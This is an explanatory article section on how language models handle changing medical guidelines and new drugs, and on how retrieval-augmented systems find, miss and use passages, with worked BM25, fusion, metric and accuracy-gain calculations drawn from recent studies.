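Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts, but this is limited evidence of outdated memory. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score about 33 on either key and match the old verdict a third of the time. With 512 questions, the margin of error on that match rate is about four points. Only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral matched the old verdict more often than guessing can explain.

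A model's general caution also affects the difference between the two scores. The old key has 237 verdicts of "not enough information" and the new key only 160, because new trials often settle open questions. A program with no medical knowledge that always answered "not enough information" would score 21.1 against the old key and 15.9 against the new one, a wider gap in favour of the old verdicts than any of the eight models had. Another such program that always answered "supported" would score 15.3 against the old key and 20.1 against the new one, so it would look up to date.

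Some wrong answers match neither the old conclusion nor the updated one. In 2006, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether people with sickle cell disease who live where malaria is common should routinely take drugs to prevent it. In 2019, it concluded that they should. Llama 3.3 answered that doctors do not recommend the drugs.

The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, as in the probiotics answer. Scores on all 16,501 questions also fell as the reviews became more recent, and every year after 2016 had a lower average than any year before 2016. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the lower scores on reviews from 2017 to 2022 cannot be explained by those reviews being missing from the data.

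Adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result to the prompt raised the F1 scores of the five models tested by 3.2 to 16.2 points, but the highest score was still only 42.2. A search can return an old review as easily as a new one, and a model sometimes answers from memory even when the retrieved passage is correct.

### Questions that name a year

Unlike the questions in *Facts Fade Fast*, the 721 that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* mention a date. Each asks what the guideline of a given year recommends on a point where two versions of the guideline differ. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

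When the question included the year of the newer version, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. When Guan and colleagues changed the year to that of the older version, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model.

They also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new statements according to the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. If a model had learned when the advice changed, its answers would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases. In 78.2%, they followed no coherent pattern over time, which suggests that the model had learned the recommendations but not reliably when each one applied.

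Studies disagree about how sharply accuracy falls at the training cutoff, the date of the newest text a model has learned from. Guan and colleagues found a gradual decline as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training text. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* used 363 questions on changes to a US COVID-19 treatment guideline between August 2021 and June 2023. Accuracy rose sharply only in models whose training data presumably included the newer version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored over 90%. The two models with earlier cutoffs, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, were also generally weaker, so the cutoff alone does not explain their lower scores. COVID-19 guidance may also be a special case, because people wrote about it so much that a new recommendation could quickly become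 common in training text.

### From the old recommendation to the new one

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested whether models update a recommendation when given the evidence. They started from the 3,411 guideline histories assembled by Guan and colleagues and used GPT-5 to judge whether each later document revised the earlier one, because a later guideline on the same topic may instead be a companion or summary. After further cleaning, 1,266 direct revisions remained, and the researchers had the full text of both versions for 379 of them.

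GPT-5 then listed every recommendation that had changed in substance, which gave 1,849 candidates. In a separate pass, it checked five conditions for each:

- The earlier guideline supports the old recommendation.
- The later guideline supports the new one.
- Both concern the same clinical matter.
- The recommendation changed in meaning.
- The change matters clinically and is more than rewording.

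A candidate had to meet all five criteria with a confidence of at least 0.80. The 1,709 that qualified include 541 additions, 152 changes of dose or schedule, 75 removals and 73 replacements. No doctor checked the whole set. GPT-5 also graded the models' answers later, so a misreading at the first step could go uncorrected during grading.

The study has three evidence conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the clinical topic and must give the current recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it also sees the old recommendation with its year. In the full-evidence condition, it sees the old recommendation and supporting text from the new guideline, and must write the updated recommendation.

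GPT-5 graded each full-evidence answer on three points: whether it reflected the change (recognition), whether it was consistent with current guidance (clinical correctness), and whether it included every clinically important part of the change (full incorporation). For example, if a guideline newly restricts a drug to patients with healthy kidneys and halves the dose, an answer that mentions only the kidney restriction would meet the criterion for recognition but not for full incorporation.

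| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
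| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The new evidence clearly helped. Zeng and colleagues compared the wording of Qwen3-4B's answers with the new recommendations, and 90.2% of the answers were closer to them than the old recommendations were. But this comparison uses the old recommendation as its baseline instead of the model's own closed-book answer, and the main results cover only the full-evidence condition. The study is therefore more informative about the errors that remain than about how many the evidence corrected. Even GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clinically incorrect recommendation for 8.4% of the revisions and an incomplete one for 22.1%.

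A minority of the remaining errors simply repeated old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. More often, it left something out, such as a condition on who should receive a treatment, or gave the wrong strength of recommendation. Outdated content was most common when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%). It was least common for additions (3.0%), where there was usually no earlier advice to keep. For replacements, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%.

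Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence over the old recommendation. Outdated content fell to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation of the updated recommendation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. The task may be part of the problem because it asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which leaves less room for every condition and dose. Longer updated recommendations were harder to incorporate fully.

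Two surgeons graded 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They judged that 52.0% fully incorporated the revision, compared with 57.3% in GPT-5's grading. Of the 144 incomplete answers, they judged 61 clinically incorrect. The other 83 left out part of the revision but were consistent with current guidance. The sample deliberately included extra replacements and other selected types of change, so these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark.

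### Drugs approved after training

For newly approved drugs, missing training text is a bigger problem than conflicting text. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 58 novel approvals in 2025. A model trained before a drug's approval may still contain some information about it, because researchers usually publish trials before the regulator decides.

A model that lacks a fact may invent one. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an example in which the open model Vicuna-13B confidently gave false information about Beyfortus, a drug then newly approved to protect babies from the respiratory virus RSV. The model answered correctly once it had search results.

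Models can do well on new documents when they have the text. For *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) wrote questions on 58 drug labels published between January 2024 and February 2025, after the December 2023 cutoff of the models they tested. With the label in the prompt, GPT-o1 scored 0.92 out of 1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.90 for overlap with the reference answer. They did not run a closed-book test. A recent label can also belong to an older drug. One of the examples is Iclusig, a leukaemia drug that the FDA first approved in 2012, so a model may know an older version of its label. Xiong and colleagues designed the closed-book test in *FDARxBench* partly to catch answers based on outdated drug knowledge.

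### Training the new advice into the model

Developers can also update the weights instead of supplying the new text with each question. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of giving a model new knowledge, including retrieval, on five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The new facts were 283 comparisons of cancer treatments published from 2025 onward. Most methods greatly improved answers to the question used for the update and to paraphrases of it. They helped less when the question reversed the order of the two treatments, although "A is inferior to B" and "B is superior to A" state the same fact. No method meaningfully improved answers when the model had to reason with the new fact or recommend a treatment without a prompt to compare the two.

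An updated model can also lose marks for correct answers when a test's answer key is out of date. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on current recommendations from US cancer guidelines. Its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung cancer questions of MedGUIDE, an older test with a largely outdated key, but rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases keyed to current standards. Its score on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, where the guideline had not changed, also rose, from 63.1% to 82.1%, so the training had not simply damaged the model's memory.

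## How a retriever finds passages and why it misses them

Retrieval can correct a model's outdated advice only if it finds current text. A retriever scores each passage against the question and ranks the passages by score. One common method scores passages by the words they share with the question, and another by similarity of meaning. Many systems combine the two methods and then rescore the best candidates.

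### Matching words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is still the standard way to search by words. A passage earns points for each query word it contains, and its score is the total. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page, gives the points for one word as:

log(*N* / *df*) × (*k*₁ + 1) × *tf* / (*k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg) + *tf*)

- *N* is the number of passages in the corpus, and *df* is the number that contain the word. The logarithm is largest for rare words, so a match on "chlamydia" earns more than a match on "urine".
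- *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Each repetition adds less than the one before. The constant *k*₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly the gains shrink. It has nothing to do with the *k* in "top *k*".
- *L* is the length of the passage, and *L*avg is the average length in the corpus. Long passages contain more words of every kind, so the formula lowers their scores. The constant *b*, usually 0.75, controls by how much.

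Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 1,000 contain "chlamydia" and 50,000 contain "urine", and *k*₁ is 1.5. With natural logarithms, the first part of the formula is 6.9 for "chlamydia" and 3.0 for "urine". A passage of average length that uses "urine" once and "chlamydia" three times scores 3.0 × 1 + 6.9 × 1.67, or 14.5. A passage twice as long with the same matches scores 11.3. A word's multiplier stays below *k*₁ + 1, or 2.5, however often the word occurs.

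BM25 works well for exact names, such as a drug or a gene, but it cannot match different words for the same thing. Without its answer options, the question about the man back from Cancun does not contain the word "chlamydia", so the most distinctive word in the passage needed to answer it adds nothing to that passage's score. The term "leukocyte esterase" does raise the score. But BM25 gives rare words more weight whether or not they matter to the diagnosis, so "insulin" and "rheumatoid", which are also fairly rare, raise the scores of passages on diabetes and arthritis.

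### Matching meanings

Embedding search can match a question to a passage that shares none of its words. One medical example is MedCPT, from the US National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained it on three years of PubMed search logs. They treated a query and an article the user clicked on as a matching pair, which gave them 255 million pairs.

MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for articles, and each turns its text into a vector. An article's score is the inner product of the two vectors: the first number in one times the first number in the other, and so on for every position, all added together. During training, the program takes a batch of pairs and treats each query's own article as correct and the other articles in the batch as wrong. The training loss, which the program tries to reduce, is:

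−log(e^(score of the clicked article) / sum of e^(score) over all articles in the batch)

If the clicked article scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Adjusting the weights to bring the fraction closer to 1 moves the query's vector towards the clicked article's and away from the others. A second loss swaps the roles of query and article, training each article to match its own query. Because the system can encode all the articles in advance, it only has to encode each new question and search for the nearest vectors.

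Jin, Kim and colleagues compared MedCPT with BM25, an older formula, on five collections of biomedical and scientific searches. They used nDCG@10, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten. MedCPT's embedding search, trained on 255 million pairs, averaged 44.3, slightly below BM25's 45.4. MedCPT beat BM25 only when a second model reranked its results, which raised the average to 51.0.

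Embeddings can also fail to distinguish names that look alike. A search for the gene MAP3K3 also returned articles that mention only MAP3K7, a mistake that word matching avoids.

### Merging two rankings

Since the two methods fail in different ways, many systems run both and merge the results. The methods score passages on different scales, so adding the scores would make little sense. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) proposed using only the ranks. Each passage gets 1 / (60 + rank) from every list it appears in, and the merged list orders passages by the sum.

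The table applies this to three invented results for the man back from Cancun.

| Passage | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia in men without symptoms | 4 | 5 | 1/64 + 1/65 = 0.0310 |
| Urinary infection in diabetes | 1 | 30 | 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275 |
| Causes of a negative urine culture | Not returned | 2 | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The chlamydia passage wins because both methods rank it fairly high. Without the 60, the diabetes passage would win easily, with 1/1 + 1/30 = 1.03 against 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. The constant stops a single first place from outweighing the other ranks, but its exact value matters little. Cormack and colleagues merged 30 rankings in a pilot and measured mean average precision, another score for placing relevant documents near the top. It was 0.2072 with a constant of 0, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2098 with 500, all higher than the 0.2016 of the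 best single ranking.

Merging doesn't always help. Sultana and colleagues compared four matched pairs of set-ups on MedQA and found that merged search was 1.85 points less accurate on average than embedding search alone, and took far longer. They suggest that embeddings were already sufficient for well-structured textbooks. Another likely reason is that BM25 handles long patient stories poorly, and merging a poor ranking with a good one can push good passages down.

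### Reranking and the choice of *k*

A reranker, usually a cross-encoder, reads the question and one passage together and outputs a relevance score. The score can reflect that a passage on chlamydia concerns newborns while the patient is 27, which two separately computed vectors may not capture. But the reranker must process every question-passage pair from scratch, so systems use it only on the candidates from the first search. Jin, Kim and colleagues trained MedCPT's reranker on 18.3 million pairs from harder queries. As wrong examples, they used articles that the retriever had ranked highly, so that the reranker would learn to reject near misses.

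Reranking has helped some systems much more than others. Across Sultana and colleagues' matched set-ups, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points for Gemma 3 but only 0.4 for Llama3-Med42-8B. *R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three rerankers on 876 medical and biological queries that often share few words with the relevant texts. The rerankers improved the results of weak retrievers such as BM25 but worsened those of NV-Embed-v2, the best of the 15 retrievers tested. Reranking the top 100 results was also less reliable than reranking the top 10, probably because a longer list gives the reranker more chances to promote a useless passage.

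The last choice is how many passages to keep, *k*. A small *k* may leave out a passage the reader model needs, and a large *k* adds distractors, passages that don't help answer the question. Sultana and colleagues kept six after noticing that much longer contexts could lower accuracy.

### Four ways to score a search

Suppose the man back from Cancun now has his diagnosis, and the question is how to treat him. A complete answer needs three facts: he should take doxycycline for a week, his sexual partners need testing and treatment, and he should have another test about three months later. The corpus contains four relevant passages, two on doxycycline and one on each of the other facts. The search returns these five passages:

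| Rank | Subject of the passage | Required fact | Precision@k | Recall@k | Coverage@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment of chlamydia | Doxycycline | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 2 | A drug trial in chlamydia | Doxycycline again | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | Chlamydia in newborns' eyes | None | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 4 | Care of sexual partners | Partners | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% |
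| 5 | How the bacterium reproduces | None | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% |

Precision@k is the share of the top *k* passages that are relevant. Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top *k*. Coverage@k is the share of required facts that the top *k* supply. The trial at rank 2 raises recall but not coverage, because it only repeats the advice on doxycycline. The passage on the repeat test is still missing at *k* = 5.

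Miss@k is the share of questions with no relevant passage in the top *k*. This question isn't a miss at any *k* because the first passage is relevant, but a reader model relying only on these five passages would leave out the repeat test. If 3 of 10 questions had no relevant passage in the top five, Miss@5 would be 30%. When each question has exactly one gold document, average Recall@k is 100% minus Miss@k.

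Coverage never falls as *k* grows, because adding a passage never removes a fact already found. Precision can rise at a particular step, as it does at rank 4, but it eventually falls because relevant passages run out. With four relevant passages in the corpus and *k* = 32, the default that Xiong, Jin and colleagues use, precision cannot exceed 4/32, or 12.5%. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged real search results, and larger values of *k* likewise lowered precision while raising coverage only slowly.

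### Why a search misses the passage

Sometimes the corpus doesn't contain the fact, so no ranking method can find it and the remedy is a better corpus. This was true of about one in eight of the MedQA questions that the two doctors checked. A textbook from 2020 cannot cover a drug approved in 2025, and a rare condition may appear in only a few case reports. Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles leave out most contraindications, so a Wikipedia corpus would be a poor place to look for a drug's dangers.

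In other cases the passage is there, but it names a disease while the question describes symptoms. Zhang and colleagues built *R2MED* to test retrieval in such cases. One of its eight sets has 118 diagnosis questions from MedQA and 56,250 textbook passages. On this set, BM25 scored 2.6 out of 100 for nDCG@10, MedCPT scored 2.0, and the best retriever scored 19.9. MedCPT may have scored low partly because it was trained on PubMed queries, which are mostly short keywords, while these questions describe a patient in about 170 tokens.

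A language model can help the retriever by guessing the diagnosis before the search. In HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical passage that answers the question, and the retriever searches with that text. For the man back from Cancun, the passage would probably contain the word "chlamydia". With passages written by GPT-4o, BM25's average over the eight sets rose from 15.1 to 37.7, higher than the 31.4 that NV-Embed-v2 scored with the original questions.

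These gains may be somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues searched for the benchmark's relevant documents using the correct answers as well as the questions, which could favour queries that contain the answer. They also found that models that guessed correctly more often also retrieved better documents. Guessing first therefore helps least on the questions a model is least able to answer without the documents.

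Splitting documents into chunks can also cause misses. Suppose one chunk ends with a paragraph introducing methotrexate, an arthritis drug, and the next begins "The drug must not be given in pregnancy." A search for methotrexate in pregnancy may miss the second chunk because it never names the drug. In a real example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025), a search for why the Philippines has so many typhoons missed the explanation because the chunk containing it referred to the Philippines only as "the country".

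Leung and colleagues studied a system that answered questions on finance, law and medicine. They replaced its fixed-length chunks with chunks that followed sentence boundaries, and passed more of them to the reader model. Together, these changes raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%. An automatic classifier attributed 207 errors to broken context before the changes and 78 after. The classifier agreed with human annotators about which stage had failed only 57.8% of the time, so these counts are less reliable than the rise in accuracy.

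A system can also find the right passage and then discard it. In the treatment example, a system that keeps six passages would lose a passage on the repeat test ranked seventh. A reranker can cause the same miss by moving a useful passage below the cutoff. A larger *k* or a better reranker can fix this kind of miss, but neither can recover a passage that the first search never returned.

Finally, a rewritten query can search for something other than what the question asks. In an example from Sultana and colleagues, the question begins with a story about a boy with asthma and asks which immune mediator an experiment describes. The rewritten query, "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator", already names a candidate, the signalling molecule IL-4. If the candidate is wrong, the search collects evidence about the wrong molecule. In a case described by Kim and colleagues,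 the model's first guess was that a child had parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus. The search was based on that guess and never returned the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne disease ehrlichiosis. Searching with the original question as well, as Sultana and colleagues do, limits the risk.

### Where one system's errors began

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) traces individual errors on MedQA back through a system to find out how often each failure leads to a wrong answer. The system's corpus is images of about 350,000 pages from medical journal articles, because extracting the text often scrambles tables and figures. An embedding search selects 2,000 pages, and a language model filters these to 100 by ranking short summaries of them. The reader, a model that can process images,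 receives the top 10 pages and the summaries of the top 20. It either answers or writes a new query, for up to three rounds, and carries notes from one round to the next.

In one case, the reader model had to name the side effect that doctors should watch for in a woman with lupus who starts taking hydroxychloroquine. The first search returned pages on the drug's uses and doses. The model then searched for "hydroxychloroquine retinal toxicity ophthalmologic screening guidelines" and found a monitoring schedule. The new query already contained the answer, damage to the retina, so the second search mainly confirmed an answer the model already had.

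The full system answered 79.4% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 71.4% for the same reader without retrieval. Much of the gain came from text search, which alone reached 74.8%. Using page images instead of text chunks added one point, a small difference for a single run. The embedding search's top 2,000 pages included a relevant one for 89.4% of questions. The filter cut these to 100 pages, which included a relevant one for 72.4%, so it discarded every relevant page for 17.0% of questions. Filtering was the harder step because it could keep only one page in twenty.

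One rater assigned each wrong answer to a main cause. The counts in the table are estimates based on the 20.6% error rate on 1,273 questions.

| Main cause | Share of errors | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss: the search did not supply a relevant page | 35.9% | 94 |
| Filter miss: the filter dropped a relevant page | 19.7% | 52 |
| Misreading: the reader had a relevant page but reasoned wrongly | 29.5% | 77 |
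| Query drift: a rewritten query moved off the topic | 14.9% | 39 |

Search problems account for about 70% of the errors. Leung and colleagues' human annotators looked for the earliest faulty stage in 377 wrong answers and placed it before the reader's step in 75% of them. The two systems and their questions differ greatly, so the similar figures only loosely support each other.

The split among the four causes is less certain. Chen and colleagues define a retrieval miss as having no relevant page in the top 100, which is also true of many filter misses, so the rater had to decide between the two. Their combined share of 55.6% is more reliable than either figure alone. Some of the misreadings may also be search failures, because a relevant page ranked 50th counts as retrieved even though the reader received neither its image nor its summary.

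The relevance labels came from Qwen3-30B, the same model that served as the filter. If it missed a relevant page as a filter, it may have missed it again as a judge, which would hide some of the filter's mistakes. Chen checked 100 of the labels by hand and found good agreement.

Rewriting the query also raised accuracy, which the error table does not show. Allowing up to three rounds, without the notes, raised accuracy on MedQA from 75.8% to 77.6%. The second round corrected about 7.6% of the questions still wrong after the first, and the third corrected only about 2.5% of them, so most of the gain came from the first rewritten query.

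A failed search did not always lead to a wrong answer. For 27.6% of questions, none of the top 100 pages was relevant, but the system got only 20.6% of all questions wrong. If the labels are right, it answered at least 7% of the questions correctly without a relevant page in the top 100, presumably because the reader had already learned the answer or could infer it.

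## Calculating how retrieval errors change accuracy

A failed search lowers the score when the model would have answered correctly from memory but abandons that answer. If the model keeps the answer, the score doesn't change. A short formula combines these effects with the benefit of successful searches.

### The gain formula

Divide the questions in a test into two groups. In one, the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question, which researchers call sufficient context. In the other they do not. The formula uses five numbers:

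- *s* is the share of questions with sufficient context.
- *a*₁ is open-book accuracy on the questions with sufficient context, and *a*₀ is open-book accuracy on the rest.
- *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the model's closed-book accuracies on the same two groups (*m* for memory).

Open-book accuracy on the whole test is *s* × *a*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *a*₀. Closed-book accuracy is *s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₀. Subtracting one from the other gives:

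gain = *s* × (*a*₁ − *m*₁) − (1 − *s*) × (*m*₀ − *a*₀)

Retrieval adds *s* × (*a*₁ − *m*₁) where the search succeeds and removes (1 − *s*) × (*m*₀ − *a*₀) where it fails. The break-even value of *s*, at which the two cancel out, is:

break-even *s* = (*m*₀ − *a*₀) / ((*a*₁ − *m*₁) + (*m*₀ − *a*₀))

The table applies this to two invented models on 1,000 questions, with the same search engine and *s* = 0.7.

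| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy, both groups | 50% | 90% |
| Open-book accuracy with sufficient context | 70% | 92% |
| Open-book accuracy without it | 40% | 80% |
| Change on the 700 questions with sufficient context | +140 answers | +14 answers |
| Change on the other 300 | −30 answers | −30 answers |
| Net gain | +11 points | −1.6 points |
| Break-even *s* | 0.33 | 0.83 |

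Failed searches lose each model 30 correct answers. The weak model gains far more than that from successful searches, but the strong model could already answer most of the questions that good passages help with. Retrieval improves the strong model's accuracy only when more than five in six searches succeed. Raising *s* by ten points adds 3 points to the weak model's accuracy but only 1.2 to the strong model's. In a gold-document test, where *s* is 1, retrieval would add 20 points for the weak model and 2 for the strong one.

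The loss term can also be negative. A passage that lacks the answer may still supply a useful hint, and then *a*₀ exceeds *m*₀ and retrieval helps.

### Raising *s* can lower *a*₁

The break-even point assumes that the four accuracies stay the same while *s* changes. But the easiest way to raise *s* is to return more passages, which also gives the reader model more text to search for the answer. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of returning more passages with a small Google model on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The system found the right source for 72.6% of questions when it returned two passages and 83.4% when it returned five. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 45.5% with two passages to 48.1% with three, then fell to 36.7% with five.

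The prompt contained the correct answer for 69.9% of questions with two chunks and 79.6% with five. If the model was always wrong when the answer was missing, *a*₁ fell from about 65% with two chunks to 46% with five, far more than the extra coverage could offset. The model accepted at most 512 tokens, and the five-chunk prompts averaged 470, so some of them were probably cut short. Models that accept longer prompts should have a smaller drop.

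### How much memory survives a failed search

*a*₀ is the hardest of the five numbers to predict. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to zero by assuming that a model never answers correctly from the wrong passages. Under that assumption, retrieval improves accuracy only if *s* × *a*₁ exceeds closed-book accuracy. For the weak model above, *s* × *a*₁ is 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, just under its closed-book accuracy of 0.50, so following this rule would mean skipping a search that raises accuracy by 11 points.

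The assumption can hold when the prompt forbids the model from using its memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a prompt that told the model to answer only from the context. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer all 147 times, for an accuracy of 0%. The same model scored 83.7% closed-book, under a different instruction, which was about six points higher than with normal retrieval.

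In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) measured the effect of retrieval under ordinary conditions, though not in medicine. They wrote questions from Wikipedia, company reports, US statutes and patents, and had GPT-5 Mini answer them with and without retrieval. They split the questions by whether the model was right closed-book and whether the top ten results included all the passages it needed.

On the three specialist collections, the model kept about half of its correct closed-book answers when the search was incomplete. On Wikipedia questions it kept only 9.6%, often because it declined to answer. It also got some questions right with neither memory nor a complete set of passages, 24.9% of them in the company reports. So *a*₀ has two parts:

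*a*₀ = *m*₀ × (share of known answers kept) + (1 − *m*₀) × (share of unknown answers found anyway)

With the company-report rates, a model that knows 50% of the answers would have an *a*₀ of about 0.37, close to the invented weak model's 0.40. A model that knows 90% would have an *a*₀ of about 0.47, far below the 0.80 in the table, and at *s* = 0.7 it would lose 11 points instead of 1.6. A stronger model would probably keep a larger share of its correct answers than GPT-5 Mini did, so the 11-point loss is a pessimistic estimate.

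Retrieval still helped GPT-5 Mini on every collection, and it helped most where the model's closed-book score was lowest. The gain was 7.1 points on Wikipedia, where the model scored 73.7% closed-book, and 33.4 points on patents, where it scored 25.0%.

### Gained and lost answers

A small net change in accuracy can hide many gained and lost answers. Buskila's April 2026 test compared a general model, Gemma 3 4B, with a medically trained one, MedGemma 4B, each with and without retrieved passages. Each of the four set-ups answered all 1,273 MedQA questions three times, 15,276 answers in total, and the majority answer to each question counted. With retrieval, Gemma gained 156 correct answers and lost 145, while MedGemma gained 124 and lost 148.

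| | Closed-book | With retrieval | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 points |
| Effect of medical training | +6.8 points | +4.1 points | |

Medical training made a clear difference, and retrieval did not. Even with passages, Gemma stayed six points behind MedGemma working from memory.

The break-even point can also be calculated from the gained and lost counts. Let *g* be the share of wrong closed-book answers that retrieval corrects and *l* the share of right ones that it makes wrong. If *m* is closed-book accuracy on the whole test, retrieval changes accuracy by (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*, which is zero when *m* = *g* / (*g* + *l*). Above this value, retrieval lowers accuracy because the model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

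*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar counts for a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The study used 500 questions each from MedQA, the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), and MedXpertQA (specialist questions with ten options). The table shows the calculated *g* and *l* for both studies.

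| Model and test | Closed-book score | Right answers spoiled (*l*) | Wrong answers corrected (*g*) | Break-even closed-book score | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, MedQA | 46.4% | 24.5% | 22.9% | 48% | +0.9 points |
| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 53.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% | 49% | −1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MedQA | 72.2% | 4.7% | 16.5% | 78% | +1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 3.2% | 11.5% | 78% | −0.4 points |
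| Qwen2.5-32B, MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 47% | +10.6 points |

The last column comes from the gained and lost counts. She et al. report changes of +2.4, −1.4 and +11.2 points, which differ slightly from the changes calculated from their counts, so the Qwen rates are approximate.

On MedXpertQA, the share of Qwen's right answers that retrieval turned wrong was larger than the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrected. Accuracy still rose by more than ten points because Qwen had so few right answers before retrieval. On MedQA, Qwen lost far fewer of its right answers than the two small models did. This may be because Qwen is larger, but the corpora also differed. She et al. searched documents from MedQA's own training set, while Buskila searched explanations from the Indian exam set MedMCQA.

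A gained answer doesn't prove that a passage contained the answer. A model that was guessing may simply have guessed again, with better luck.

Retrieval can change few of a very strong reader's answers. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) includes a 300-question law exam on which the model scored 92.7% closed-book and 96.3% with retrieval. With retrieval, the model gained 21 correct answers and lost 10. This could still be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.07 if retrieval had no effect. With a reader this good, a test needs many more than 300 questions to measure the effect of retrieval.

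### What the Gemma experiment leaves open

Buskila's experiment cannot show whether the search or the reader was at fault. The system cut the explanations into chunks of 512 tokens and dropped those too dissimilar to the question. It then reordered the rest by a mix of similarity and shared words and kept the top three. At least one chunk survived for 96% of prompts, so the search usually found something similar to the question. But nobody checked whether the chunks contained the answer, so *s* is unknown. A better corpus might have helped if *s* was low, whereas a high *s* would mean that the two readers made poor use of good passages.

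Buskila suggests that the exam questions may mostly require reasoning, which a passage cannot supply, and that MedGemma may already have learned what the explanations contain. A 4-billion-parameter model may also struggle to combine three new passages with a long patient story.

The test covers one exam, one corpus and one embedding model. Both readers ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which can shift accuracy by a few points, but a paired comparison of the same model with and without passages largely cancels out this effect. Either reader may have been trained on MedQA questions. The results provide little evidence about larger models.

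### Searching only when memory is weak

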